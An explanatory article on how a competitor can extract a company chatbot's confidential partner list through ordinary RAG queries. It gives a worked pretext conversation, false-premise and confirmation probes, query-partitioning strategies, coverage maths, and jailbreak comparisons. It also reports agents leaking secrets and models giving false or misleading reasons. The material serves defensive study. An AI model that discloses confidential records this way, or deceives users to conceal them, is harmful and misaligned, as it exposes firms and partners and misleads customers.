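# How customers and competitors can extract a confidential partner list from a helpful company chatbot

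## How a company chatbot comes to hold a confidential list

A company chatbot answers questions in ordinary language on a company's behalf, usually from a window on its website. Its language model learned from general text that contains little about the company's own manuals, prices and contacts, so the company connects the model to its internal documents. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up internal text relevant to each question and the model answers from it. The documents and records that the chatbot can search are called its knowledge base.

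Anyone who can question such a chatbot can gradually collect what its knowledge base contains. Recovering a large share of a knowledge base this way is called dataset extraction. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, name enterprise chatbots among the main applications of RAG and formally describe an attacker who submits questions over many rounds and pools the answers.

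The example throughout is an invented firm that sells stock-control software to shops and small manufacturers. Its partners, 400 independent companies, resell the software, install it and train users. The firm keeps its list of partners confidential. Each partner's record contains its name, town, specialism, purchase discount and contract renewal date. The firm runs a public support chatbot, which retrieves five records for each question.

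### From a question to an answer

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG systems, describes an indexing stage in which software cleans the documents, cuts them into short passages and turns each passage into a vector. This happens before anyone asks the chatbot a question. A vector is a row of numbers, typically several hundred, that a trained model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A partner record is short enough to fit into one passage, so the example firm's index holds 400 partner vectors alongside the vectors for its help articles.

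A shop owner asks the chatbot who can help her near Leeds. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes how this kind of system produces an answer. The system turns her question into a vector, and the retriever, or search component, finds the stored vectors closest to it. The system then combines the matching records and her question in a single prompt. The generator, a language model, writes the answer from the retrieved text and what it learned in training.

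Handing the model only the k records that best match the question is top-k retrieval. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, a study of extraction through ordinary-looking questions, write it as follows:

$$D_k(q) = \underset{d \in D}{\operatorname{arg\,top-}k}\ \operatorname{sim}(q, d)$$

D is the knowledge base, d is any one record in it, q is the question, and sim is a score for how alike d and q are. The system scores every record against the question and keeps the k records with the highest scores. For the example firm, k is five.

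The score is usually cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector had only two numbers, the first high for texts about finding local help and the second high for texts about invoices. The shop owner's question might get (3, 1), the record of a partner in Leeds (2, 1), and a help article on correcting an invoice (1, 3). To compare the question with each text, we multiply their vectors entry by entry, add the results, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. This gives 0.99 for the partner's record and 0.60 for the article, so the record goes into the prompt and the article probably does not.

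The design comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which also notes that approximate methods can find the best matches without examining every document, so the search stays fast when the collection is large. The paper's retriever had already been trained to find documents that answer general-knowledge questions from two collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The best document for such a question is the one that contains the answer, and anyone may read it.

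The same rule applies when a firm uses this search on private records. The formula takes only the question and the record as inputs, not who is asking or whether the record is confidential, so a firm that wants access rules has to build them around the search. The search also returns a fixed number of records, k, unless the operator sets a minimum score. If k is five and only two partners work in Leeds, the other three places go to the records with the next-highest scores, presumably partners in Bradford, Wakefield and Huddersfield.

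The prompt that reaches the generator contains the firm's standing instructions, the shop owner's question and five complete partner records, including discounts and renewal dates. The shop owner sees a much shorter answer, perhaps two company names and their telephone numbers. Only the generator determines which details from the records appear in that answer.

### How the partners got into the knowledge base

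The partner list could have reached the example firm's knowledge base in several ordinary ways, without anyone deciding to publish it.

The most direct route is an export from the customer database, added so that the chatbot can answer questions about licences and support contracts. Partners also buy from the firm, so the export includes their records and the column showing discounts. Onboarding papers are another route. A welcome pack for new partners may include a table of who covers which territory. The pack is kept in the same shared folder as the installation guides, so when someone sets the indexing software to read that folder, it indexes the table too.

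A chatbot can also accumulate the list more slowly, from support tickets. Old tickets are often the best source on an unusual fault because they record what fixed it. The engineer may also have named a partner in Hull that had the same fault the month before. A few thousand such tickets may together name most of the partners. Yao and colleagues use a similar case as their motivating example, in which a paid troubleshooting assistant draws on a software vendor's private tickets and internal notes.

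Bodea and colleagues describe the same kind of accident in general terms. People put names, addresses or case details into documents without realising that the files will later be indexed. In many organisations, they add, staff in all departments can open every stored document, and those with editing rights can add sensitive material by mistake. In one of their examples, which is close to the partner list, a question about financial agreements between companies returns the terms of a contract. They reviewed research papers and did not audit companies, so their work makes these routes plausible but doesn't show how common they are.

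The last route is different because the firm wants to disclose some partner names. Customers keep asking who can help them near Leeds or Cardiff, and sending them to a salesperson is slow. The partners also want the referrals. So a manager asks for the chatbot to answer these questions, which means giving it the partner records. The manager has approved giving one or two names to a customer who needs them, but the same records and search also let the chatbot give 400 names to one person, which nobody has approved.

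This last case is the hardest for the firm because a chatbot that recommends partners needs a list of them, so the firm cannot simply call the records a mistake and delete them. By contrast, the firm can delete a stray discount column from an export once somebody notices it.

### What the list is worth to a rival

Bodea and colleagues define confidential information as sensitive data that parties share under an explicit or implicit agreement to keep it secret. The example firm's contracts contain such an agreement about discounts and renewal dates. The partners' names are harder to classify, because a partner in Leeds may well advertise that it installs the firm's software, while the firm keeps the full list of partners to itself.

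A rival vendor could use the roster in three ways. It could recruit the listed companies, which already know how to sell and install this type of software, without having to find them one at a time. It could look for places where the firm is weak. If 60 partners work in the north-west of England and two in all of Scotland, the rival knows where customers wait longest for help. And if the chatbot's answers include discounts or renewal dates, the rival knows what it has to offer each partner and when to call.

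A single entry on the partner list reveals little. The firm tells customers every day that a particular company in Leeds resells its software. But a competitor can infer that the firm is weak in Scotland only after seeing most of the list. Someone who has collected 30 of the 400 partners and found none in Scotland may just not have reached the Scottish ones yet, whereas finding none among 380 suggests a real gap. The harm therefore isn't proportional to the number of names disclosed, and a firm that judges each answer in isolation will find all 400 harmless.

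Research on extraction usually values a knowledge base by what it cost to build. In *Silent Leaks*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) quote construction costs of $120 million for Cyc, $10 million for YAGO and $5.1 million for DBpedia, three large general-purpose collections of facts, and argue that such sums give an attacker a motive to copy instead of build. Yao and colleagues make a similar case for companies' internal troubleshooting guides and licensed documents, and add that an attacker could use the stolen material to run a substitute assistant. Neither argument fits the partner list well. Its four hundred short records are tiny beside Cyc, and the rival has no use for a copy of the firm's chatbot. The list's value comes from the decisions it informs, and depends on how hard partners are to find in that trade. Where every reseller appears in a public directory, the names alone may be worth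 very little, and only the terms would matter.

### Who asks, and what they can see

A threat model describes who the adversary is, what they can do and what they want. Arzanipour and colleagues sort adversaries by whether they can inspect the system's internals and whether they already know some of the data. An employee with access to the database is at one extreme. The adversaries who matter here are outsiders who can only type questions and read answers, which researchers call black-box access.

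Someone asking the chatbot for partner names may be a real customer, who might want a few more names than she needs so she can compare prices, and stop at ten. A competitor posing as a customer is more patient and usually knows something about the trade. It will already know a few of the partners from trade fairs or from having lost a sale to them, which makes it more like what Arzanipour and colleagues call an "aware observer", an outsider with partial knowledge of the data. The two look much alike to the chatbot, at least for the first several questions.

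The questions may also come from an automated program. *Pirates of the RAG* (Di Maio et al., 2024) describes one that uses a freely available language model to write each new question based on what earlier answers revealed. The paper uses models small enough to run on a home computer or, in principle, a smartphone, so a competitor needs no special equipment and no employee to write the questions.

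All three see the same information. In the threat model of Yao and colleagues, the attacker sees only the final answers, without similarity scores or document identifiers, and cannot alter the knowledge base. The attacker knows roughly what the knowledge base covers, because product pages usually make this clear. If they don't, one harmless opening question may be enough to find out. Wang and colleagues likewise assume a person who behaves like a normal user and records every question and reply. The query budget is the number of questions this person can ask before cost, a limit or detection stops them.

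The rival succeeds if it gets most of the partners' names, correct and current. Yao and colleagues define the attacker's goal as the share of distinct records that the system retrieves over all the questions, but a retrieved record may not appear in an answer. If five partner records enter the prompt and the answer mentions two, the rival has two names. The generator may also invent a plausible company, and the knowledge base may still contain partners who left last year. Suppose there are 400 current partners and the rival collects 300 names, of which 60 belong to former partners and 20 to companies that do not exist. It then has 220 of the current partners, or 55%, and cannot tell which names are correct until it starts calling the companies.

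### Neighbouring problems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *social engineering* in its glossary as an attempt to trick someone into revealing information, such as a password. A competitor who poses as a customer of the example firm uses the same kind of trick on a chatbot instead of an employee.

Prompt injection means getting text into a model's input that the model then follows as an instruction, against the developer's intention. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that developers put their own instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, and that current language models enforce no boundary between the two. In its example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. An attacker who plants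 instructions this way has to get a document into the system, but the rival who wants the partner list plants nothing, because the firm itself put the records in the knowledge base.

A user can also extract data by typing a hostile instruction into the chat, such as a command to copy out everything in the prompt. Wang and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which asks only questions that a normal user might ask. Filters can often recognise the hostile command, but an ordinary question contains much less that would identify it as an attack.

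Ordinary software breaches differ again, because they depend on a fault. In SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a field on a web page, and a badly written site runs it, sometimes exposing the entire database. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by stopping the database from treating the input as code. Wrong permissions on a storage folder are also a fault that somebody can correct. A chatbot can reveal the partner list while working as designed. When the shop owner asks about Leeds, the search ranks the records correctly, the generator reports them accurately and the database password stays secret. The same is true when a competitor asks about Leeds, York and every other area in turn.

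## Why a helpful assistant answers, and how this differs from a jailbreak

A competitor who asks the example firm's chatbot about partners in York gets an answer for the same reasons that a customer does. Developers train language models to do what a user asks unless their training or instructions give them a reason not to. The firm has instructed the chatbot to recommend partners, and the search has just supplied records containing their names. The firm would treat a refusal as a fault and correct it, because the chatbot would also turn away a shop owner in York who needs an installer.

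Verbatim extraction is getting the chatbot to copy out its retrieved text on command. Implicit extraction is collecting the same facts from its normal answers to ordinary questions. Yao and colleagues point out that this method does not trigger refusal rules. Implicit extraction suits a rival who wants the partner list but doesn't need the records' exact wording.

### Requests that fit the chatbot's job

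Requests that draw out partner names take a few general forms, and honest customers use all of them. In the simplest, the user describes a plausible problem that a partner could solve, such as a broken scanner in a shop in a particular town, and nobody checks whether the shop exists. The details help the search find the records for that town and the generator write a useful reply.

The role a user claims changes which answer seems appropriate. Someone who says she has just started at a partner company has a good reason to ask who covers the neighbouring territory, and a customer's accountant might reasonably ask when a support agreement ends. A public chatbot without a login has no way to verify such claims.

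A user can also state something false and wait for the correction. If someone tells the chatbot that a certain company covers York when it doesn't, the chatbot may well reply with the right name. Firms want accurate chatbots, and one that didn't correct the error would send a customer to a company that can't help her.

Other users ask the chatbot to complete or check something they already have. In a confirmation question, the user supplies a name and asks the assistant to confirm or deny it. Either answer helps a rival, since a yes identifies a partner and a no rules a company out. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies on AI agents, describes a checking request that went further. The experimenters put sensitive messages in the mailbox of an agent's owner without marking them as secret. When someone other than the owner asked for the messages, the agent handed them over with a Social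 Security number and a bank account number unredacted. The same person then asked the agent to cross-check what it had retrieved, in case it had held something back, and it complied.

In the remaining form, the user asks for slightly more than the last answer gave, such as a partner's specialism after its name, or partners in the next town after those in Leeds. Each request is a natural follow-up, and the previous answer supplies the reason for it.

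All of these fit into one short conversation. A man tells the example firm's chatbot that he manages a small chain of clothes shops and that the scanners in his Leeds branch have stopped updating the stock count. He asks who could come and look. The chatbot recommends Ravensgill Systems and Otterburn Tills, which reveals that both are partners and work in Leeds. He then pretends he thought Ravensgill only dealt with restaurants. The chatbot replies that Ravensgill specialises in fashion retail and Otterburn in restaurants, which reveals both partners' specialisms.

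He then mentions a second branch, in York, and asks whether Pennywell IT is still the partner there, though it never was. The chatbot suggests Fossgate Stock instead, which reveals a third partner and rules out Pennywell. He would rather deal with one company for both branches, so he asks if anyone covers both towns. The chatbot replies that Ravensgill does, and that Nidd Retail in Harrogate can stand in when Ravensgill is busy. He now knows part of Ravensgill's territory and the name of a fourth partner. Finally, he asks whether Ravensgill will still be a partner next year, since he doesn't want to change installers again, and the chatbot tells him that Ravensgill's agreement is up for renewal in March.

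A reviewer at the firm would probably object only to the last answer, because the partner contract makes the renewal date confidential no matter who asks. The four names are close to what the manager approved when the firm decided to let the chatbot make referrals.

### What models treat as confidential

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a study for the software company Salesforce, comes close to testing whether a model will withhold a renewal date without a specific instruction. The researchers filled two simulated companies with invented records in Salesforce's customer-database software. The first company sells to businesses and has 29,101 records, and the second sells to consumers and has 54,569. About two-thirds of the experienced professionals they recruited rated the first company's data as realistic or highly realistic.

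Nine language models then worked as agents that could search these records. Huang and colleagues wrote 3,800 ordinary work tasks and 480 queries for information that the agents should withhold. The queries covered other customers' contact details or orders, internal performance figures, and company knowledge such as unpublished pricing and the rules for judging sales leads. Refusal was the only correct response, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had refused or otherwise shown that it recognised the information as confidential.

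With ordinary instructions, hardly any agent refused. In the business company, the highest refusal rate was 2.1% for single queries and 2.9% in longer conversations. The measure counts refusals, not leaks, so an agent that looked for the pricing rules and didn't find them scored as badly as one that printed them. Even so, the agents almost never treated the requests as improper, although these queries asked for protected information directly. The questions about Leeds and York are much harder to recognise as requests for protected information.

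Huang and colleagues then added guidelines telling the agents to decline requests for sensitive information. They compared refusals with success on two customer-facing tasks, answering questions from the company's articles and matching an ambiguous name to the right record. The results for five of the nine models, in longer conversations, show how unevenly the guidelines worked:

| Model | Refusals, ordinary instructions | Refusals, with secrecy guidelines | Task success, ordinary instructions | Task success, with secrecy guidelines |
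|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.4% | 47.9% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.4% | 23.8% | 26.1% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 21.3% | 26.5% | 22.7% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 17.9% | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.4% | 1.7% | 22.0% | 28.1% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that secrecy reduces task performance. Across all nine models, average success fell from about 20.1% to 17.6% in conversations, but only from 15.5% to 14.7% on single queries. Some models did worse, others barely changed, and a few improved. The guidelines' limited effect on refusals seems more serious for the example firm. Under the guidelines, GPT-4o mini refused 62.9% of single queries, the best result of any model, but only 47.9% in conversations of several turns, which is how support chats usually run.

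All of those models are now old. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer ones in October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The vendor of the test's simulated business software produced the benchmark, so it has an interest in showing that companies need such tests. But a person read every run that the grading code flagged and made the final decision.

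One of their 41 tasks resembles the question about Ravensgill's contract. A customer asks about the health of its account, and the answer appears next to a confidential score for the risk that the customer will not renew. Twelve of the 19 models gave the customer the score in at least one of three runs, and seven of those twelve did so in all three. The other seven models never did. Some models instead told the customer that no such score existed, which Sadon and colleagues count as a false claim.

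Models differed even more across 12 tasks, most of which put a confidential field, such as internal discount guidance, beside the answer, while a few used planted false documents. Claude Opus 5.5 committed a violation in 3 of 36 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 33. The best current models evidently recognise many business secrets, so it is no longer true that models in general lack this ability, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison with the near-zero scores of 2025.

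Sadon and colleagues also checked whether models scored well by refusing everything. For several tasks they wrote a "safe twin", a version that looks the same but makes the requested action proper. In one, an internal message and a note on the customer's ticket show that the company now shares the risk score with customers, so the model should provide it. Models refused safe twins in only 7 runs. But a model can still avoid violations by accomplishing little. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the four lowest violation rates, yet it did the task correctly in only 30 of 122 answered runs.

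### Whether the information fits the setting

The risk score is the same in both versions of the task, and only the company's rule about who may see it differs. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) makes the same point about privacy in general, holding that information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which somebody shared it. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists five things that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person or company the information concerns, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes between them.

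In the Leeds referral, the firm sends a partner's name and telephone number to a shop owner on the understanding that she needs an installer. When the rival asks, the sender, the partner and the type of information are the same, but the recipient is a competitor and the understanding is false. *Capable but Careless* (2026) treats a departure from the setting's norms on any such point as a violation, so the rival's question leads to one. The chatbot has no evidence of the violation because its only information about the recipient and her reasons comes from the user.

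Experiments in this tradition mostly tell the model who the recipient really is, which makes the judgement easier. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 125 office scenarios in which an agent had to send a message on an employee's behalf. The agent's search returned four facts that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not see. Depending on the model, the agent disclosed at least one sensitive fact in 15.8% to 50.9% of scenarios. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also passed on only 53% of the necessary facts. Models that conveyed more of what the recipient needed also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4.

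The models generally leaked less in messages to people outside the company than in internal ones, which is encouraging for a public chatbot. GPT-4.1 revealed something sensitive in 8% of its messages to outsiders and 43% of those to superiors. But the models still misjudged which facts to share with whom, and Fu and colleagues give the example of revealing a walk-away price during a negotiation.

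GPT-5 leaked substantially more when the user said the task mattered and asked it to be thorough and concrete. When the user also pointed to the relevant sources, the share of scenarios with a leak nearly doubled. Neither instruction is hostile, and a customer who wants a complete answer might write something similar. GPT-5 also conveyed fewer of the necessary facts when pressed this way.

Within the GPT-4.1 family, larger models leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may have overlooked sensitive details in long documents, or that the larger ones may have put the user's wishes ahead of unstated norms, but they did not test these explanations separately. More reasoning before the answer helped GPT-5 only slightly. An instruction to withhold sensitive information cut GPT-5's violations from 27.8% to 21.3% of scenarios, but also cut the share of necessary facts it conveyed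 from 93% to 81%. A language model graded these results and agreed with human labels 83% to 91% of the time, so small differences deserve little weight.

An agent's general ability doesn't predict how well it protects confidential information. *Capable but Careless* compares agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf and finds that leakage differs by more than 80 percentage points among agents that are about equally good at their tasks. Earlier experiments reviewed in *PrivacyFlow* found that models disclose sensitive information even when they show that they understand they shouldn't, so ignorance of the norm isn't always the cause.

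A confidentiality instruction works far better when it is strong and specific. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a workplace in which AI agents divided up project work on behalf of four employees. Two of the employees had told friends in confidence that they wanted to avoid a colleague who had harassed them, and other agents kept asking for reasons. With no such instruction, 71% of the agents disclosed the wish to avoid him. A general instruction reduced this to 29%, and a strong, specific one to 1%.

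The agents' discretion caused other problems. Of the 135 that tried to keep their employee away from the colleague, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, and most runs ended with the work still unassigned. The example firm could run into the same trouble. A good model will probably follow a rule never to mention discounts or renewal dates, but the firm cannot write an equally clear rule about names because it wants the chatbot to give some of them out. If told to protect "the list", the chatbot might falsely tell a customer in York that no partner works there, and the firm would lose a referral.

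### Persuasion

Persuasion techniques that psychologists have long studied in people can also work on language models. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports on 126,000 conversations in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making regulated drugs, which the models should refuse. Classic principles of persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The same team's preliminary work on an older model, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), had already identified authority and commitment as effective. Authority resembles the claimed role. Commitment, which means getting agreement to something small before asking for more, resembles the small step beyond the last answer.

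The effects vary a great deal between models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested the opposite approach on nine models, which is to make an extreme request, get a refusal, and then ask for less. The smaller requests were for a negative opinion about some class of real institution. Claude Opus 5 complied with 29.3% of them when they came first and 65.8% when they followed a refusal. The same sequence lowered compliance by 23 percentage points on Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 15.5 on GPT-5.6 Sol. All nine models complied less often when the request followed a harmless factual question than when it came first.

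Both studies concern requests that a model is inclined to refuse, and neither involves a company's records. They are relevant to a rival who starts by asking for every partner in the country, but hardly to one who starts by asking about Leeds, because the chatbot will answer that question without persuasion. Another of Jordan's results is closer to the partner list case. He took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and had a model rewrite each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of them on every attempt, although the new requests put no pressure on them.

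### How this differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request it was trained or instructed to refuse. In a typical case, such as the drug requests in the persuasion experiments, the answer itself is forbidden, no matter who asks or how often.

Some jailbreaks also take many steps. Crescendo, which Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described in 2024, starts with harmless questions about a topic and builds on the model's replies until it reaches the forbidden request. Later attacks called "foot-in-the-door" follow the same pattern, and Jordan cites average success rates of 84% to 94% for them in papers from 2024 and 2025. The early part of such a conversation looks much like the man asking about his scanners, but it ends in one answer that the model should never have given. Anyone who read only that answer could tell that something had gone wrong,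 whereas the referral to Fossgate Stock looks like good service.

| | Single-message jailbreak | Gradual jailbreak such as Crescendo | Implicit extraction of the partner list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it violates | A rule against the answer | A rule against the final answer | The secrecy of the whole list, though each referral is permitted |
| Refusal to overcome | Yes | Yes, at the later steps | Usually none |
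| Intent visible in one message | Often | Often in the last request | No, if the questions are well chosen |
| Effect of a model update | Can block known methods | Can help if training covers whole conversations | Little, unless referrals suffer too |
| When the harm occurs | With the forbidden answer | With the final answer | Gradually, over many answers |

The two kinds of attacker also respond to refusals differently. A jailbreaker who is refused an answer still wants it and has to find another way to get it. The extraction program that Wang and colleagues built checks each reply for a refusal and, when it finds one, becomes less likely to choose similar topics, since a refusal usually means that the question lay outside the knowledge base. The program doesn't need any particular answer, so it can move on to another part of the collection. A rival who is refused an answer about York has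 used up only one question and can ask about another town.

Developers repair jailbreaks by collecting conversations in which the model gave a forbidden answer, marking those answers as wrong, and training the model to refuse in similar cases. This works poorly here because most of the answers in the rival's conversations with the example firm's chatbot would be correct referrals. Training the model to refuse the rival's questions would also train it to refuse customers who ask the same things.

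The boundary between jailbreaks and extraction depends partly on the chatbot's written instructions. If they forbid it to reveal renewal dates and the man with the clothes shops gets one anyway, his last question counts as a jailbreak, even though he asked politely. The same conversation can also contain permitted referrals, which still reveal partners. A firm that looks only for forbidden disclosures may stop the chatbot from revealing renewal dates and wrongly believe that it has protected the list.

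### Would a better model notice?

This weakness may be partly temporary, because a better-trained model could notice some of what the rival is doing. A capable model with sensible instructions can refuse to list all the partners, and the results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that it can usually keep a confidential field out of an answer. A capable model may also notice a strange pattern within one conversation. Someone who asks about eleven towns in alphabetical order does not sound like a shop owner, and the model could ask what he needs or suggest that he speak to the sales team.

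But the model has access only to what is in its prompt. When the rival closes the chat and opens a new one, the prompt contains the firm's instructions, the new question and five records, with nothing about the other ten towns. The firm would have to link the conversations itself, which is difficult on a public website without accounts. A new chat also removes whatever caution an earlier refusal added. Jordan cites a study of attacks over several turns in which the success rate was 54.7% overall and 6.6% in conversations that began with a refusal. That comparison is observational, and the harder requests may have drawn more refusals at the start.

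Suppose, then, that the rival sends exactly the message that a real customer would send. If *m* stands for everything in the prompt, the chance of an answer is the same for both:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid m, \text{rival}) = P(\text{answer} \mid m, \text{customer})$$

A more capable model can change this probability, but not for the rival alone. Suppose that in one month 1,000 customers each ask the chatbot for a referral, and a rival has 100 questions to ask in the same words. If the chatbot refuses half of these questions at random, about 500 customers are refused, and most of them won't try again. The rival loses less, because it can open a new chat after each refusal and get all 100 answers in about 200 attempts.

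Better models could still help, because real messages from customers and rivals are never quite identical. A person working through a list of towns may leave out the small irrelevant details that customers include, or show too little interest in the repair. A model that picked up such signs would do better than chance. But the rival can also use a capable model to invent a shop, a fault and a reason for urgency each time. The benchmarks described here don't show whether the defender or the attacker gains more from better models, because none of them tests a user who spreads harmless questions over many separate conversations.

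Sadon and colleagues advise companies to enforce data rules outside the model, for instance by checking every reply for confidential fields. Such a check could have blocked Ravensgill's renewal date, but it would have let all four partners' names through because the firm wants its customers to have them.

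## How small answers add up to the whole list

The conversation about the shops in Leeds and York revealed four partners, or 1% of the example firm's list. If a list has N partners and each answer names at most k of them, a rival needs at least N/k questions to collect the whole list. With 400 partners and five names per answer, that is 80 questions. A rival who supplies names for the chatbot to confirm faces the same limit, because the model can only confirm partners whose records the search has just retrieved.

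The rival could finish in 80 questions only if no name appeared twice. In practice, answers repeat names, and repeats become more common as the rival's list grows.

### If each answer were a random draw

Suppose that each answer names five partners drawn at random from the 400. The chatbot names every partner it retrieves, so coverage, the share of the list reached so far, is the same for retrieved and disclosed records. Any one partner, say Fossgate Stock, has a 5 in 400 chance of appearing in a given answer and a 98.75% chance of not appearing. The chance that it stays hidden through q answers is 0.9875 multiplied by itself q times. The same is true of every partner, so the number of names that the rival can expect to have after q questions is

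$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^{q}\right)$$

| Questions asked | Expected names | Coverage | New names expected from the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| 80 | 254 | 63% | 1.8 |
| 200 | 368 | 92% | 0.4 |
| 239 | 380 | 95% | 0.25 |
| 367 | 396 | 99% | 0.05 |

Later answers add fewer new names because the rival already has most of them. After 80 questions, about three of the next five names are repeats. After 367, only four partners are missing, and finding the next one takes about 20 questions. Collecting all 400 takes about 520 questions on average. The last four names therefore take about as many questions as the first 340, and few rivals would bother with them.

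Repeats also help a rival who doesn't know how long the list is. If answers were random draws, the share of repeats among the latest names would be a fair estimate of how much of the list the rival had. A rival who had already seen 90 of the last 100 names could estimate that about a tenth of the list was still missing.

### Why similarity search repeats itself

A search that ranks records by similarity normally returns the same five records for the same question, rather than a random five. Some records also rank highly for many different questions, which researchers call hubness. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021), a paper on finding videos from written descriptions, shows hubness in several search models, where a few videos came up extremely often and others never did. *NeighborRetr* (2025) reports the same pattern in image search, where many pictures seldom appeared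 among the 15 best matches for any description.

Text search has the problem too. *HypRAG* (2026) explains that a document whose vector lies near the centre of the collection is fairly close to everything, so the search retrieves it almost regardless of the question. The paper tested this with 100,000 passages and 6,980 questions, each returning ten passages. With one poor variant of the search model, about 2,550 passages filled all 69,800 results, and the other 97.45% never appeared. Random draws would have missed about half.

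A milder imbalance would still slow the rival considerably. Suppose that 100 of the example firm's partners have descriptions broad enough to match almost any request, and that they take four of the five places in an average answer. The other 300 partners share the fifth place. After 239 questions the rival would have about 265 names instead of 380. It would probably overestimate its progress, because about 91% of the names in its latest answers would be familiar although it had only 66% of the list. It would need about 810 questions to reach 380 names.

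Random draws therefore overstate how quickly an extractor who asks without a plan would succeed, and even an extractor with a plan can be slow on real collections. RAGCrawler, the extraction program that Yao and colleagues built, needed between 200 and 1,107 questions to make a system retrieve half of a 1,000-document collection at ten documents per question, while random draws would have needed 69.

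The wording of the questions also matters. Qi and colleagues scored each extraction method by the number of distinct records it retrieved as a share of all records returned, including repeats. Questions made of random word fragments scored 20%. Random sentences scored only 12%, because a model wrote them all from the same instruction and they were too similar. The researchers then required each new question to differ from earlier questions and from the text already retrieved. This raised the score of Wang and colleagues' program, which asks ordinary-looking questions, from 24.5% to 35.5%.

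### Dividing the list

A rival can avoid many repeats by asking about parts of the list that don't overlap. Suppose that 60 of the example firm's partners work in the north-west of England, and that each has one main area and one main trade:

| Area | Clothing | Food and drink | Hardware | Manufacturing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 22 |
| Liverpool | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
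| Lancashire | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Cheshire | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 17 | 11 | 18 | 60 |

Asking about each combination of area and trade takes 16 questions. Fourteen of the combinations have five partners or fewer, so the chatbot can name each group in one answer. The other two are in Manchester, which has seven partners in food and drink and six in manufacturing. Both groups are too large for one answer. If the records also include the size of customer each partner serves, the rival can ask separately about partners that serve small and large businesses in those two groups, which takes four more questions.

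The rival then has all 60 names after 20 questions, while random draws from the same 60 partners would take about 54. If the rest of the country divided equally well, getting the whole list would take about 133 questions.

This count assumes that the search returns only partners in the area and trade named in the question, but a similarity search also returns near matches. A question about clothes shops in Cheshire also returns three near matches, perhaps from Manchester. These are probably repeats, but they suggest that Cheshire has no more clothing partners, because the search would be unlikely to return Manchester shops if it did. A partner with an oddly worded record may still never appear, so the true number of questions is likely higher than 133.

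### Extraction as a coverage problem

At each step, the rival has to decide which question will probably add the most new names. Yao and colleagues model this choice as an adaptive stochastic coverage problem. It is adaptive because each question can depend on earlier results, and stochastic because the system may not always retrieve the same records for the same question. Some systems, for instance, use a language model to reword each question before the search.

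Let S be the set of questions asked so far, and let Φ stand for everything that chance decides inside the system. For a question q, the system retrieves the set of records O<sub>Φ</sub>(q). Coverage is the number of distinct records in all those sets together:

$$f(S,\Phi)=\left|\bigcup_{q\in S}O_\Phi(q)\right|$$

The expected marginal gain of a new question is the number of new records it should add on average, given the history ψ of earlier questions and the records they retrieved:

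$$\Delta(q\mid\psi)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(S\cup\{q\},\Phi)-f(S,\Phi)\mid\psi\right]$$

Suppose that a question about Wakefield would retrieve five particular partners. Asked first, it gains five. If answers about Leeds have already revealed three of the five, it gains two. Further questions may reduce that to one or zero but can never raise it, because the rival doesn't lose names it already has. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. If Y is the set of records that a question retrieves, R the set seen by some early point and R′ the larger set seen later, then

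$$|Y\setminus R|\ \ge\ |Y\setminus R'|$$

The left side counts what the question would add early on, and the right side what it would add later.

The general theory comes from Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, who illustrate it with sensors that monitor an area. A new sensor helps a lot when there are few others and less when there are many. If sensors sometimes fail, it pays to place them one at a time and check which ones work before choosing the next location. Golovin and Krause proved that a greedy strategy, which always takes the step with the highest expected gain, does well on any problem of this kind. Yao and colleagues proved that extraction is such a problem. For a budget of B questions, the result is

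$$\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage of greedy}]\ \ge\ \left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage of the best strategy}]$$

Since 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, a greedy extractor gets on average at least 63% as much as the best possible strategy would with the same number of questions.

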